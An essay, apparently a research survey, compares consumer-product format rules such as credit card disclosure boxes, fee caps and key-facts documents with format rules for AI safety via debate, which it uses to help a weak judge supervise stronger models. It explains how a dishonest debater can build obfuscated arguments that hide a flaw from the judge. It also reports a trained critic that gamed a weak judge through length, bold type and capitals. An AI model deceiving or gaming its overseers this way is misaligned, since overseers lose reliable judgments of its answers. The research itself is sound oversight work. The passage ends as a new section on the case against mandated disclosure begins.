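# Mandated standardization and simplification of consumer products as precedents for debate format rules

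## Complex products, AI debates and the case for fixed formats

Consumer protection law regulates the form of many products as well as the truth of what sellers say about them. Legislators and regulators prescribe the table in which a lender lists its charges, define the rate its advertisements must quote, cap particular fees, and in some markets decide which features a product may have. They do this mostly for products that buyers find hard to compare, such as credit cards, mortgages, pensions and insurance. AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their overseers. Two systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side wins. Researchers who design debates also set rules for the length, parts, evidence or language of an argument. Both kinds of rules are meant to protect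 someone who must choose between options without being able to inspect them fully.

A buyer comparing two credit card offers faces dozens of terms in each contract, such as separate rates for purchases and cash withdrawals, an introductory rate that lapses, late and foreign transaction fees, and the order in which payments reduce different balances. The buyer can understand each term and still not know which card will cost less, because the cost depends on how the terms combine over a year of use. Some of this difficulty may be deliberate. In *Strategic Obfuscation*, Linhares and Monte (2025) model a firm that chooses how hard its product is to understand, and they find that the firm may encourage customers to learn part of the truth while still leading them into mistakes. However, in the experimental markets of *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025), adding features that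 complicated a product without adding value was a fragile tactic, because buyers disliked complex products.

Suppose a judge must decide between two AI systems that disagree about whether a bridge design is safe, and each presents a forty-step argument. The judge can follow any step but cannot check all eighty. The dislike of complexity that protects a card buyer does little to help the judge, because the correct answer may need the longer argument.

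### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Training rewards each debater for winning, with no separate reward for truth. Honesty is supposed to emerge from the competition, provided that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

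"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate over where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Each debater picks the reply most damaging to the other side rather than listing all the merits of Alaska or Bali, so a single line of argument can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

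Debate could let a judge settle questions that the judge could not work out alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, too many for any judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. A judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length) can check answers to problems in the class NP without help. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger.

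Irving and colleagues also ran one experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them falsely. They took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the truthful debater won 88.9% of the time. Much of this success depended on a format rule that required the lying debater to commit to one false digit before revealing anything. Without that rule, the truthful debater won 74.4% of the time.

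### Obfuscated arguments

Bob can win the prime-counting game only if he knows which half-count is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often keep the honest one from knowing which part of the argument was false. They used the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can feasibly locate.

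They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. Does it have any prime factors, other than possibly itself? The honest debater runs a standard test which shows that it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. If both are true, the number has no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one is false. But a debater who could always say which one, for any X, could keep halving the range and would reach a factor after about a thousand steps, and nobody has found a practical way to factor a number of this kind and size. (Strictly, both claims should concern factors no larger than the number's square root. The larger of its two factors always lies above the root, so otherwise X alone would show which claim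 to reject.)

Someone can know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. The primality test shows with little computation that a conclusion is wrong, but it doesn't locate the error. An expert in physics who has solved hundreds of similar problems may likewise be sure of an answer but unable to find the bad step in an unfamiliar derivation.

The honest debater cannot simply tell the judge that the dishonest argument must contain a flaw somewhere, because the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists that it contains an error but cannot find it. Spot checks barely help, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

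Barnes and Christiano show how to build such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. The debater can split each of these statements the same way. After ten rounds the argument rests on 1,024 statements, one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

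Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could more easily reject the obfuscated argument in the factoring example than in the physics ones. The judge might learn that errors in proofs about primality tests are easy to find and factors are not, and so give more weight to a failed search for errors in the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable clue in physics, where they believed they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. Honest physics arguments were also long and depended on many steps all being right. The problem disappears if both debaters can write out their arguments in full for a checker to read, but debate was meant to handle arguments too long to write out.

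*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists this problem as the primary way in which a debate protocol would fail to reach the result that a full expansion of the argument would give. Theorists have responded with new protocols, including prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees depend on stability, meaning that the conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on that protocol for the same class of problems.

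### Debate research in 2026

Researchers now use debate mainly to train models and to help a weak judge mark a stronger model's answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines the first use in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model is trained on scores from another model and tends to learn how to fool it. One Gemini model both solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. It held up as training continued, while accuracy without a critic declined.

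That result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe critiques that, even under the limit, were full of bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. They keep only the first debater's opening answer at deployment. In their account, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but do not grade the answers.

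Debate has a mixed record as an aid to judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped on three of five model pairings. On those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain.

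### Four kinds of consumer rule and their counterparts

Displacement occurs when a firm or debater responds to a rule by moving cost or complexity to something the rule does not cover. A bank that responds to a limit on late fees by raising its interest rate has displaced the charge. A rule's coverage is the set of products, terms or debate moves it applies to, and it determines where displacement can go. For example, the word limit used by Kenton and colleagues covered critiques and rebuttals, but not the original solution or the private reasoning that each debater wrote before speaking.

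Barnes and Christiano had already seen something like displacement. Their dishonest debaters first won by being evasive and ambiguous, so they required explicit claims and objections and added a form of cross-examination. Those rules dealt with the evasion and ambiguity but not with obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano remark that such arguments are less obviously useful in free-form debate, where a dishonest debater has easier tricks. One plausible reading is that the rules moved the difficulty from the wording of the argument to its size.

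Consumer law offers four kinds of rule to compare. One of them, fixed disclosure, prescribes how a seller presents the main terms. The seller must use either a disclosure box, a table with a layout fixed by law, or a key-facts document, a short standardized description that the buyer receives before purchase. The debate counterpart is an argument template, such as the claims and objections just described. Templates may tend to grow longer, as the box for American credit cards did.

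A comparison figure reduces a product to one officially defined number, such as an annual percentage rate, so that buyers can rank offers. In a debate, this would be a score attached to an argument or to its parts. Irving and colleagues suggest a version for arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, in which debaters state their confidence in each point and an opponent may attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. The match is imperfect because the judge must assess a debater's stated confidence as another claim, while anyone with the contract and the formula can recompute an annual rate.

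Fee caps set a legal maximum on a particular charge. The closest debate rule is a length limit, such as the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues allowed to hold their human judges' attention. This is the loosest of the pairings, because a fee is purely a cost to the buyer, while words take up the judge's attention but may also carry information the judge needs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own limit of 150 words or fewer kept the critic from explaining some objections clearly.

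Product standardization fixes some or all features of the products that may be sold, or limits how many different products a seller may offer. The equivalent in debate would be to limit which arguments are allowed. Barnes and Christiano suggest something similar when they propose looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws.

### How far the analogy goes

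Consumer products and AI debates differ in several ways that limit the comparison. A debater wins by exposing misleading details in the other side's argument, while a bank may find it more profitable to copy a rival's fine print than to expose it. Buyers also want different things from a credit card, so a regulator often cannot say which choice was right, but debate researchers can test a rule on questions whose answers they know. Researchers can also retrain AI debaters, which a regulator cannot do with a bank.

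No published work appears to compare consumer-product rules with debate format rules, though some comes close. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) connects AI with confusing prices, but the AI is the buyer. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, mention a customer hearing two vendors as an everyday debate, and ask which rule for picking the winner best serves an uninformed judge. In their main example, a politician hears two economists, each of whom must supply four historical cases. Both can, so the politician learns nothing. But if the politician announces a preference for cases from countries with seven-letter names, the economist with more cases to draw on is more likely to satisfy it. An arbitrary restriction on form thus helps the side with more evidence. The result requires that the judge can verify every case submitted, which an obfuscated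 argument prevents.

In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute invites economists to consider whether a receiver who knows that an AI system is trying to deceive them could get more information out of it by "limiting the form the message has to take". This question comes closest to the case for fixed formats, but nobody has yet answered it for debate.

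## What economic models predict when a format is imposed

Economists have studied for decades whether buyers do better when a rule restricts how sellers price or present their products. Their results differ, mostly because their models use different assumptions about what buyers overlook and what sellers can change in response. Economists solve each of the market models below for an equilibrium, in which no seller could earn more by changing its own prices or terms while the others kept theirs. A rule helps buyers if it moves the market to an equilibrium that is better for them.

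### Why competition may leave a charge hidden

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, point out that many sellers don't reveal everything to customers, although in theory they should end up doing so. If a bank hides a fee, sensible customers should assume that the fee is high, and a rival with a low fee should advertise it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine, even though ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over its life.

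Gabaix and Laibson give an example about hotels. A room costs a hotel $100 to supply. Each guest also spends $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. If no guest thinks about extras when booking, competition pushes the room price down to $80. A rival hotel now offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the charges elsewhere. A guest who hears the warning could pay the rival $100, or could book the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis, an inconvenience worth $10. The second option comes to $90, so the guest stays with the first hotel and the rival gains nothing by warning people. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

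The result depends on how many guests are myopic, meaning that they ignore the extras unless someone points them out. Hotels can keep the charge hidden when

share of myopic guests > cost of avoiding the charge ÷ highest possible charge.

In the example, the right-hand side is $10 ÷ $20, or one half. Suppose three quarters of guests are myopic. The average guest then spends $15 on extras, so competition sets the room price at $85. Myopic guests pay $105 with extras. Informed guests pay $85 and bear $10 worth of inconvenience, and the total of $95 is still less than the $100 at the honest hotel. If only 40% of guests were myopic, the room would cost $92 and the total for informed guests would be $102, so the honest hotel could win them over.

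Disclosure could therefore work by bringing the share of myopic guests below one half. If it informs too few guests to do that, it makes things worse for the rest. With 60% myopic, the room price rises to $88 and the remaining myopic guests pay $108. A cap on the charge raises the threshold instead. If the law limits extras to $12, the threshold becomes $10 ÷ $12, or about 83%, and hotels can no longer hide the charge when three-quarters of guests are myopic. They would charge $10 for extras and $90 for the room.

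Every guest would then pay $100, the same as the average before the cap. In this model, a successful rule leaves the average price unchanged, but it ends a subsidy from inattentive guests to attentive ones and saves the attentive ones the trouble of avoiding the extras.

Gabaix and Laibson are themselves doubtful about regulation. A bank account gives access to thousands of services with their own fees, and no single figure summarizes those fees the way the cost per page summarizes a printer's ink costs. They write that "nobody yet knows how to compel transparency" and that limits on mark-ups often do more harm than good. They also expect sellers to keep inventing new add-ons as buyers learn about the old ones.

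### How a rule can free a buyer's attention

*Browsing versus Studying* (Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi, 2021) assumes that buyers are rational but have limited attention. Suppose a person has 30 minutes to choose a bank account. Finding an account's advertised annual price takes 5 minutes, and reading its small print takes another 25. The person can either study one account in full or compare the annual prices of six. An account costs a bank $60 a year to run and is worth $100 to the customer.

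Without a rule, comparing the six annual prices is useless, because a bank that advertises $20 may charge another $80 in penalties. The customer has to study a contract instead, and studying one takes the whole half-hour. Each bank knows that a customer who has read its contract has no time to read another, so it can charge the full $100, perhaps as a $90 annual price and $10 in other charges.

Now suppose a regulator caps the other charges at $30. Banks were charging only $10, and they respond by raising those charges to $30. But the customer now knows that no account can cost more than its annual price plus $30, and can safely spend the half-hour comparing six annual prices. Banks therefore have to compete on the annual price, which falls to $30. The total is $60, which is what the account costs to run.

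A cap of $80 on the total price would do much less. A bank could still advertise a price of $20 and hide $60 of other charges, so the customer would still have to study one contract, and every bank would charge $80. To bring the price down to $60 with a cap on the total, the regulator would need to know the banks' costs and adjust the cap whenever those costs changed, which a cap on the other charges doesn't require.

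This argument assumes that time spent checking one seller leaves less time to compare several. Heidhues and colleagues have no direct evidence of that trade-off and infer it partly from studies in which people stop searching abruptly after looking at a few options. The benefit remains in a variant of the model without the trade-off, in which people see more headline prices than small print.

The model in Heidhues and colleagues implies that a loose cap would be enough, but they call that part of their result unrealistic. Some hidden terms harm the buyer more than they save the seller, as when a food producer skimps on safety. In such cases a loose cap may do little, and buyers gain more as the cap tightens. Earlier models of search predicted that price caps would backfire, because a cap narrows the differences between sellers and gives people less reason to compare them.

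Heidhues and colleagues find a similar benefit from requiring every seller to offer a basic product without extra charges, provided buyers can take it without reading about the alternatives. People who don't want the extras no longer have to study a contract to avoid them, so they can compare sellers instead. Banning the more elaborate versions can also strengthen competition, but it hurts people who want them.

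Buyers must also trust the regulator, or they will go on reading the small print. They must find the rule easier to understand than the contracts it governs. Sellers may also invent new fees to get around the rule. In the bank example, one new charge outside the cap would make the customer spend 25 minutes reading again.

### How buyers can push sellers towards a common format

Sellers may also adopt a common format without a rule requiring it. *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) gives the example of a household choosing between three electricity tariffs.

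| Tariff | Fixed monthly charge | Price per kilowatt-hour | Monthly bill for 530 kilowatt-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £20 | 13p | £88.90 |
| B | £10 | 14p | £84.20 |
| C | £10 | 15p | £89.50 |

A household that doesn't know how much electricity it uses cannot easily compare A with B or C, but it can see that B is cheaper than C. One rule of thumb is to choose B, because B is certainly cheaper than one of the other offers and A may not be. The rule makes sense even if sellers pick their formats at random, because the cheaper of two random prices is on average lower than a single random price.

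If enough households look only at the largest group of tariffs that share a format, and choose the cheapest of those, a company that invents its own format will lose customers. The companies that share a format have to compete on price, which falls to cost. Households then have even more reason to favour the common format, because it has become a sign of a good price.

Gaudeul and Sugden also find equilibria in which every company keeps its own format and charges more than cost, or in which cheap tariffs in a common format exist alongside expensive ones in nonstandard formats. A mandate could move a market from high prices to low ones without covering every company. Once the companies share a format, none gains by abandoning it alone, so they may follow the rule without enforcement unless they collude. This requires at least three companies, because if one of only two left the format, the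 other would no longer share it with anyone.

These results depend on how households narrow down their options. They might instead pick the cheapest tariff in each format and then guess between those. If all three companies charged the same, A would attract half the customers, and B and C a quarter each. A company would gain by using a different format, so the common format would not last.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the more hopeful version. *Do Consumers Prefer Offers That Are Easy to Compare?* (Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2011) found that some subjects did not favour comparable offers, but enough did to deter sellers from adding needless complexity. In a later experiment, *Do Consumers Take Advantage of Common Pricing Standards?*, buyers were more likely to inspect offers in a common format, but the theory holds only if they also buy those offers.

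Gaudeul and Sugden also describe a private company imposing a format. Sellers on Pricewatch, a search engine for computer parts, sometimes listed a memory module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at the checkout. Pricewatch then required every seller to offer a standard form of shipping, capped the charge for it, and warned customers about sellers who left the shipping cost blank. Many sellers charged exactly the maximum, as the model of Heidhues and colleagues predicts. Their listed prices were still easy to compare, because they all left out the same shipping fee.

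In the model, every household buys the same amount of the same product, so variety in tariffs serves no purpose. Real tariffs differ partly because households differ, so a common format may remove choices that some households want.

### What a rule does to the terms it leaves out

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants an agent to do several tasks but may be able to measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the agent may neglect the others. A disclosure box leads customers to reward the terms inside it, so a seller could similarly neglect the other terms.

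Suppose a bank's product team divides its time between improving the terms in the box and handling complaints, which the box leaves out. Let x be the hours it spends on the boxed terms and y the hours it spends on complaints. In a simple version of the model,

y = m − kx.

Here m stands for the team's own reasons for doing each kind of work well, such as professional pride, and k is the number of hours of complaint handling the team gives up for each extra hour on the boxed terms. The formula follows if the team values an hour of either kind of work at m and its effort costs ½x² + ½y² + kxy. If customers reward work on the boxed terms with an extra s per hour, the team also sets x = m + s − ky.

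If m = 9 and k = 0.5, the team spends 6 hours on each kind of work before the mandate, when s is zero. The box makes customers notice the terms inside it, which raises s to 3. The team then spends 10 hours on the boxed terms and 4 on complaints.

If customers value an hour of either kind of work equally, they gain, because 14 useful hours have replaced 12. If they value an hour on complaints three times as much, the total falls from 24 units to 22, and the mandate has made them worse off even though the terms in the box have improved. In general, extra reward for the boxed terms helps only if an hour spent on them is worth more than k times an hour spent on what the box omits. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for the agent's dislike of uncertain pay, which this version ignores.)

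The harm occurs only if k is positive, meaning that work on one task makes work on the other harder. Complaint handling would not suffer if k were zero. It would improve if k were negative, as k might be if writing clearer terms also prevented complaints.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why an employer may pay a fixed wage "even when good, objective output measures are available". By the same logic, a regulator may do better to leave a format alone than to standardize the part that is easy to measure. Mexico's official fee index for pension funds is one test of this, because it reduced several charges to a single number.

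### What happens when searching becomes easier

The last model concerns rules that make prices easier to find, such as a requirement to supply data to a public comparison site. In Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), *A search cost model of obfuscation*, several sellers offer the same product. Some shoppers see every price without searching, while the others must visit sellers one at a time. Each visit takes some unavoidable time, such as the drive to the shop, and the seller can make it longer by burying its fees or delaying a quote. Shoppers don't know how long a visit will take until they make it.

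Ellison and Wolitzky assume that shopping becomes more tiresome the longer it goes on. Someone who has spent 40 minutes learning one price is less willing to look for another. The most expensive seller can therefore make visits slightly longer, raise its price slightly, and still make the sale. Because it always has this incentive, the highest price in the market rises until it reaches what a monopolist would charge. An actual monopolist would have no reason to lengthen visits, since its customers have nowhere else to go.

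Suppose the unavoidable part of a visit takes 10 minutes, and any visit of 25 to 40 minutes is long enough to keep customers from trying a second seller but short enough that they are willing to try a first. If all sellers add the same amount of time, they can add 15 to 30 minutes. If a comparison site then cuts the unavoidable part to 2 minutes, sellers can add 23 to 38. The range of obfuscation rises by the 8 minutes the site saved, and the distribution of prices does not change.

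Shoppers need not end up where they started, because the model allows a range of visit lengths and doesn't settle which one will occur. Ellison and Wolitzky show that every level of welfare the searching shoppers could have had before remains possible, and that better ones may become possible. For example, if the unavoidable part of a visit had taken 35 minutes, cutting it to 2 would allow visits of 25 minutes, which were impossible before. But the gain isn't guaranteed, and it would come entirely from time saved, not from lower prices.

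The exact offset also assumes that wasting a customer's time costs the seller nothing. If it costs something, sellers waste no more time than they need to. The highest price then stays below the monopoly level when the unavoidable part of a visit is too short to stop people from searching again, so easier searching can lower prices somewhat. Ellison and Wolitzky think that evidence from online shops fits a partial offset better than a complete one.

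Ellison and Wolitzky, like Heidhues and colleagues, treat buyers as people whose patience or attention runs out. The two groups reach different conclusions because the rules they consider act on different things. A comparison site reduces a difficulty that sellers can restore, whereas a cap on hidden charges stops sellers from doing harm unless they find a new charge. Ellison and Wolitzky's model would also predict lower prices if a rule could stop sellers from adding any time to a visit and the unavoidable part of the visit was short.

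### When a mandate should help

The models conflict most directly over caps on secondary charges. Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts that sellers who lose revenue from a capped charge will raise the headline price, so the average buyer pays as much as before. The model by Heidhues and colleagues predicts that the headline price will fall because sellers now have to compete on it. Studies of limits on American credit card fees can help decide between them.

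Taken together, the five models suggest that a mandate should help buyers under these conditions:

1. The rule limits the charges that buyers don't have time to check. Buyers should then compare more sellers and pay less in total, even if sellers raise the limited charges to the maximum. Under a cap on the total price, sellers should bunch at the cap.
2. Disclosure reaches enough of the buyers who were overlooking a charge. The charge should fall sharply once the share of such buyers drops below the threshold. Short of that, those who still overlook it should pay slightly more than before.
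3. At least three sellers compete, and enough buyers favour offers they can compare. A seller who abandons the format should lose customers, and most sellers should keep it even after the government repeals the rule. The European Union's limits on package sizes, many of which ended in 2009, might provide a test.
4. The terms outside the rule matter little to buyers, or sellers gain little by neglecting them. Where neither is true, those terms should get worse as the ones inside the rule improve.
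5. Sellers cannot cheaply replace the difficulty that the rule removes. The time it takes to find out what a product really costs should fall and stay down, instead of creeping back as contracts or sales calls grow longer.
6. Buyers know about the rule, understand it and expect the government to enforce it. Where they don't, they should go on reading the small print, and prices should hardly move.

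## Disclosure boxes and key-facts documents

Since 1989, American credit card companies have had to print a table of their main terms on or with the offers they send out. The table is known as the Schumer box, after Charles Schumer, the congressman who sponsored the law behind it. Harvey (2014) recounts in *Opening Schumer's Box* that Schumer first campaigned for a cap on card interest rates and turned to disclosure when he could not find the votes. He expected customers to pick cheaper cards once they could compare terms, and issuers to cut their charges to win those customers.

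Congress passed the law requiring the credit card disclosure box in November 1988, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending; Credit and Charge Card Disclosures* (1989), published that April, implemented it. Some secondary sources date the box to 2000, probably because of a revision recorded that year in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal. The revision took effect in September 2000, and issuers had to comply by October 2001.

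### What the credit card box fixes

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers the rule. Its *§ 1026.60 Credit and charge card applications and solicitations* requires the box to give the annual rates for purchases, cash advances and balance transfers. If a card has an introductory rate, the issuer must state when it ends and what rate follows. The box must also show any penalty rate and what triggers it, the annual fee, the grace period before interest starts, and the charges for late payments, foreign purchases and several other events.

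The rule requires the purchase rate to appear in at least 16-point type and the main rates and fees in bold, under headings close to those in the CFPB's model tables. An issuer that charges $10 a month for the account must also print the yearly total of $120 and put only the $120 in bold. Issuers cannot advertise a plan as 0% in the box if the customer might later owe interest for the same period.

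The CFPB also excludes some information from the box. The box may not list fees for optional services such as travel insurance, or for replacing a lost card. The conditions for losing an introductory rate go directly below it. The rule sometimes favors brevity over accuracy. For example, an issuer that raises a rate only when a payment is more than 60 days late should describe the trigger as "make a late payment", which makes the card sound harsher than it is.

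The issuer still decides how many rates and fees a credit card has. If the rate depends on the customer's credit record, the issuer may list every possible rate or give only a range, such as 9.99% to 17.99%. The issuer also controls the letter and the envelope around the disclosure box. On a website, it may put the box behind a link that applicants cannot bypass, but it doesn't have to make them scroll through it.

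The law fixes the rows of the table and lets the issuer decide how much to put in them. A debate template with fixed headings for claims and evidence would give debaters the same freedom unless it also limited the number of claims under each heading.

### How the box grew

*Numbers Game* (Frank, 2010) measures how issuers used that freedom. Frank, who worked for the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, counted the separate quantities in the box on the most commonly mailed offer from each of the 25 largest issuers. The average box held 13 numbers in November 1999 and 33 in May 2009. By May 2010, after most of the CARD Act, a federal law restricting card pricing, had taken effect, the average was 25.5. Frank calls the rise from 13 to 33 a 250% increase, but it is roughly 150%.

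| Average numbers in the box, rounded | November 1999 | November 2009 | May 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rates | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Penalty fees | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Other fees | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Everything else | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Many of the new penalty numbers came from late fees that varied with the customer's balance, usually in three steps. Issuers also added penalty rates. Frank argues that the law cannot be to blame, since it only makes issuers state the prices they have chosen. The boxes in the sample held from 5 to 55 numbers. The simplest, from a credit union, listed two interest rates, a grace period, a late fee and a fee for exceeding the credit limit.

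That comparison shows that the law didn't require 33 numbers, but not that issuers caused all of the growth. The 2000 revision, which became mandatory in 2001, required issuers to add their rates for cash advances and balance transfers to the table. The average box gained about 12 of its 20 extra numbers between 1999 and 2004, and the revision probably accounts for some of those. It doesn't easily explain the further rise after 2004, or why some issuers' boxes were several times as long as others'.

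A count of numbers is also a crude measure of difficulty, because a customer who pays the full balance every month can ignore most of the interest rates. Customers don't have to memorize a table that is in front of them, either, yet Frank uses a memory limit to conclude that a typical customer misses more than three-quarters of the prices. The limit is a 1956 estimate by the psychologist George Miller that people can keep about seven items in mind.

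Issuers also made the box less prominent without changing its contents. According to the Federal Register, some shrank the type to fit longer disclosures into the same space, while the accompanying letter showed a low introductory rate in large print. Others put the table on the back of the application or on the last page. The Federal Reserve Board responded by requiring 18-point type for the purchase rate and advising at least 12-point type for the rest. To reduce clutter, it also moved the explanation of penalty rates out of the table, although a few card companies warned that customers might overlook it outside the table. The current rule puts the explanation back in the table.

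These revisions changed the appearance of the box, whereas the fall in 2010 followed restrictions on the pricing itself. The CARD Act banned introductory rates that lasted less than six months and limited increases on existing balances. It also changed how payments were divided among balances, which made it less profitable to charge several rates on one card. Frank attributes most of the drop to simpler interest rates. The evidence is a single observation soon after the law changed, and the drop is somewhat smaller when issuers are weighted by size. It still suggests that a regulator who wants a short box may have to limit the number of prices a card can have.

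### Tests of better forms

Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested how much a better layout could achieve. The two economists, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, designed a new three-page mortgage form. The first page summarized all the key costs, and the form left out anything they considered confusing or less important, even if the law required it. They then showed 819 recent borrowers the papers for two imaginary loans. Half saw the forms then in use and half saw the prototype.

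Borrowers using the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for those using the prototype. The gain was 16 percentage points for simple loans and 22 for loans with features such as optional insurance and early repayment penalties. It also varied widely between questions.

| What borrowers had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
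| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Optional credit insurance in the loan | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing in two years | 68% | 44% |
| Amount borrowed | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A balloon payment (a large lump sum) | 30% | 30% |

The existing forms did badly partly because they omitted or blurred some of the answers. For example, they stated only that a borrower "may" have to pay a penalty for early repayment, without giving its size. But they did show the interest rate, and a third of borrowers still could not find it. Lacko and Pappalardo also gave this group a fuller cost estimate than the law required, so many real borrowers were probably worse informed.

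The larger gain on complex loans is encouraging for anyone designing a template for arguments. But those loans were complex because they had extra features, and the form could list each feature on its own line. A template that listed each step of an obfuscated argument on its own line would not show the judge which step is false.

*How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) asked people to invest, whereas Lacko and Pappalardo had asked them to find facts on a form. American mutual funds must give investors a prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages, and regulators had proposed letting funds send a summary of two to four pages instead. In the experiment, 186 Harvard staff members each divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. Each person later received 0.1% of the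 final value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100. One third saw only the full prospectuses, another third saw only the summaries, and the rest saw the summaries and could ask for the full versions, though few did.

The summaries made no statistically significant difference to the fees people paid or to the past returns of the funds they chose. People who received them decided in 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 minutes for the others. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but for the stock portfolios the margins of error allow for a saving of at most about 0.2 percentage points in total fees.

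One part of the experiment had a nearly unambiguous right answer. Half the participants were investing for only a month, so they should have avoided sales charges, which they had little time to earn back. A fund with an extra 2% charge would have to outperform a cheaper one at a rate of about 27% a year to make up the difference within a month. These participants nevertheless paid average charges of 3%, two percentage points above the lowest available. The summary did not help them, although it included the charges. Participants either didn't understand the charges or gave them too little weight, and they ranked fees below past performance when asked what had mattered to them.

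Everyone in the experiment had the same number of funds to choose from, so it could not show whether people would use the nine minutes they saved to compare more funds, as the model of Heidhues and colleagues would predict.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a much larger experiment in 2022, reported in *Digital design for financial products and services* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The FCA had 6,045 people apply for an imaginary high-cost loan on a mock website. One group saw a convoluted description of the loan on the first page, and another saw a simplified one. A third group saw the simplified description there and again just before deciding whether to accept the loan. Two more groups had to click once to see the description.

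Of the people shown the convoluted text, 26% correctly answered a four-option question about how repayments worked, when guessing would give 25%. Simplifying the text raised the figure by 8 percentage points, and showing the simplified text twice raised it by 13. Hiding the convoluted text behind a link or a menu lowered the figure by 11 to 13 points, and few people clicked to find it. No version helped people calculate the interest they would owe. In the research note's summary, simplification improved knowledge of the amount borrowed, but in the detailed results it improved knowledge of repayments.

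The simplified text had little effect on what people did. Just over half of those shown the convoluted text accepted the loan, and simplification did not clearly change that share. People assigned to see the simplified text twice asked to borrow about £16.50 less on average, out of roughly £345, but Belton and colleagues treat this difference as only indicative. The loans were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to choose carefully.

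The three experiments suggest that a clearer form helps people find a fact but often doesn't change what they choose. Like the mortgage borrowers, a debate judge has a definite question to answer. But the borrowers could read most of the answers off the page, and a judge can do that only if the template requires debaters to write down the decisive point.

### The case against mandated disclosure

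Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think governments should largely give up on forms like these. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a short summary of the argument in their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

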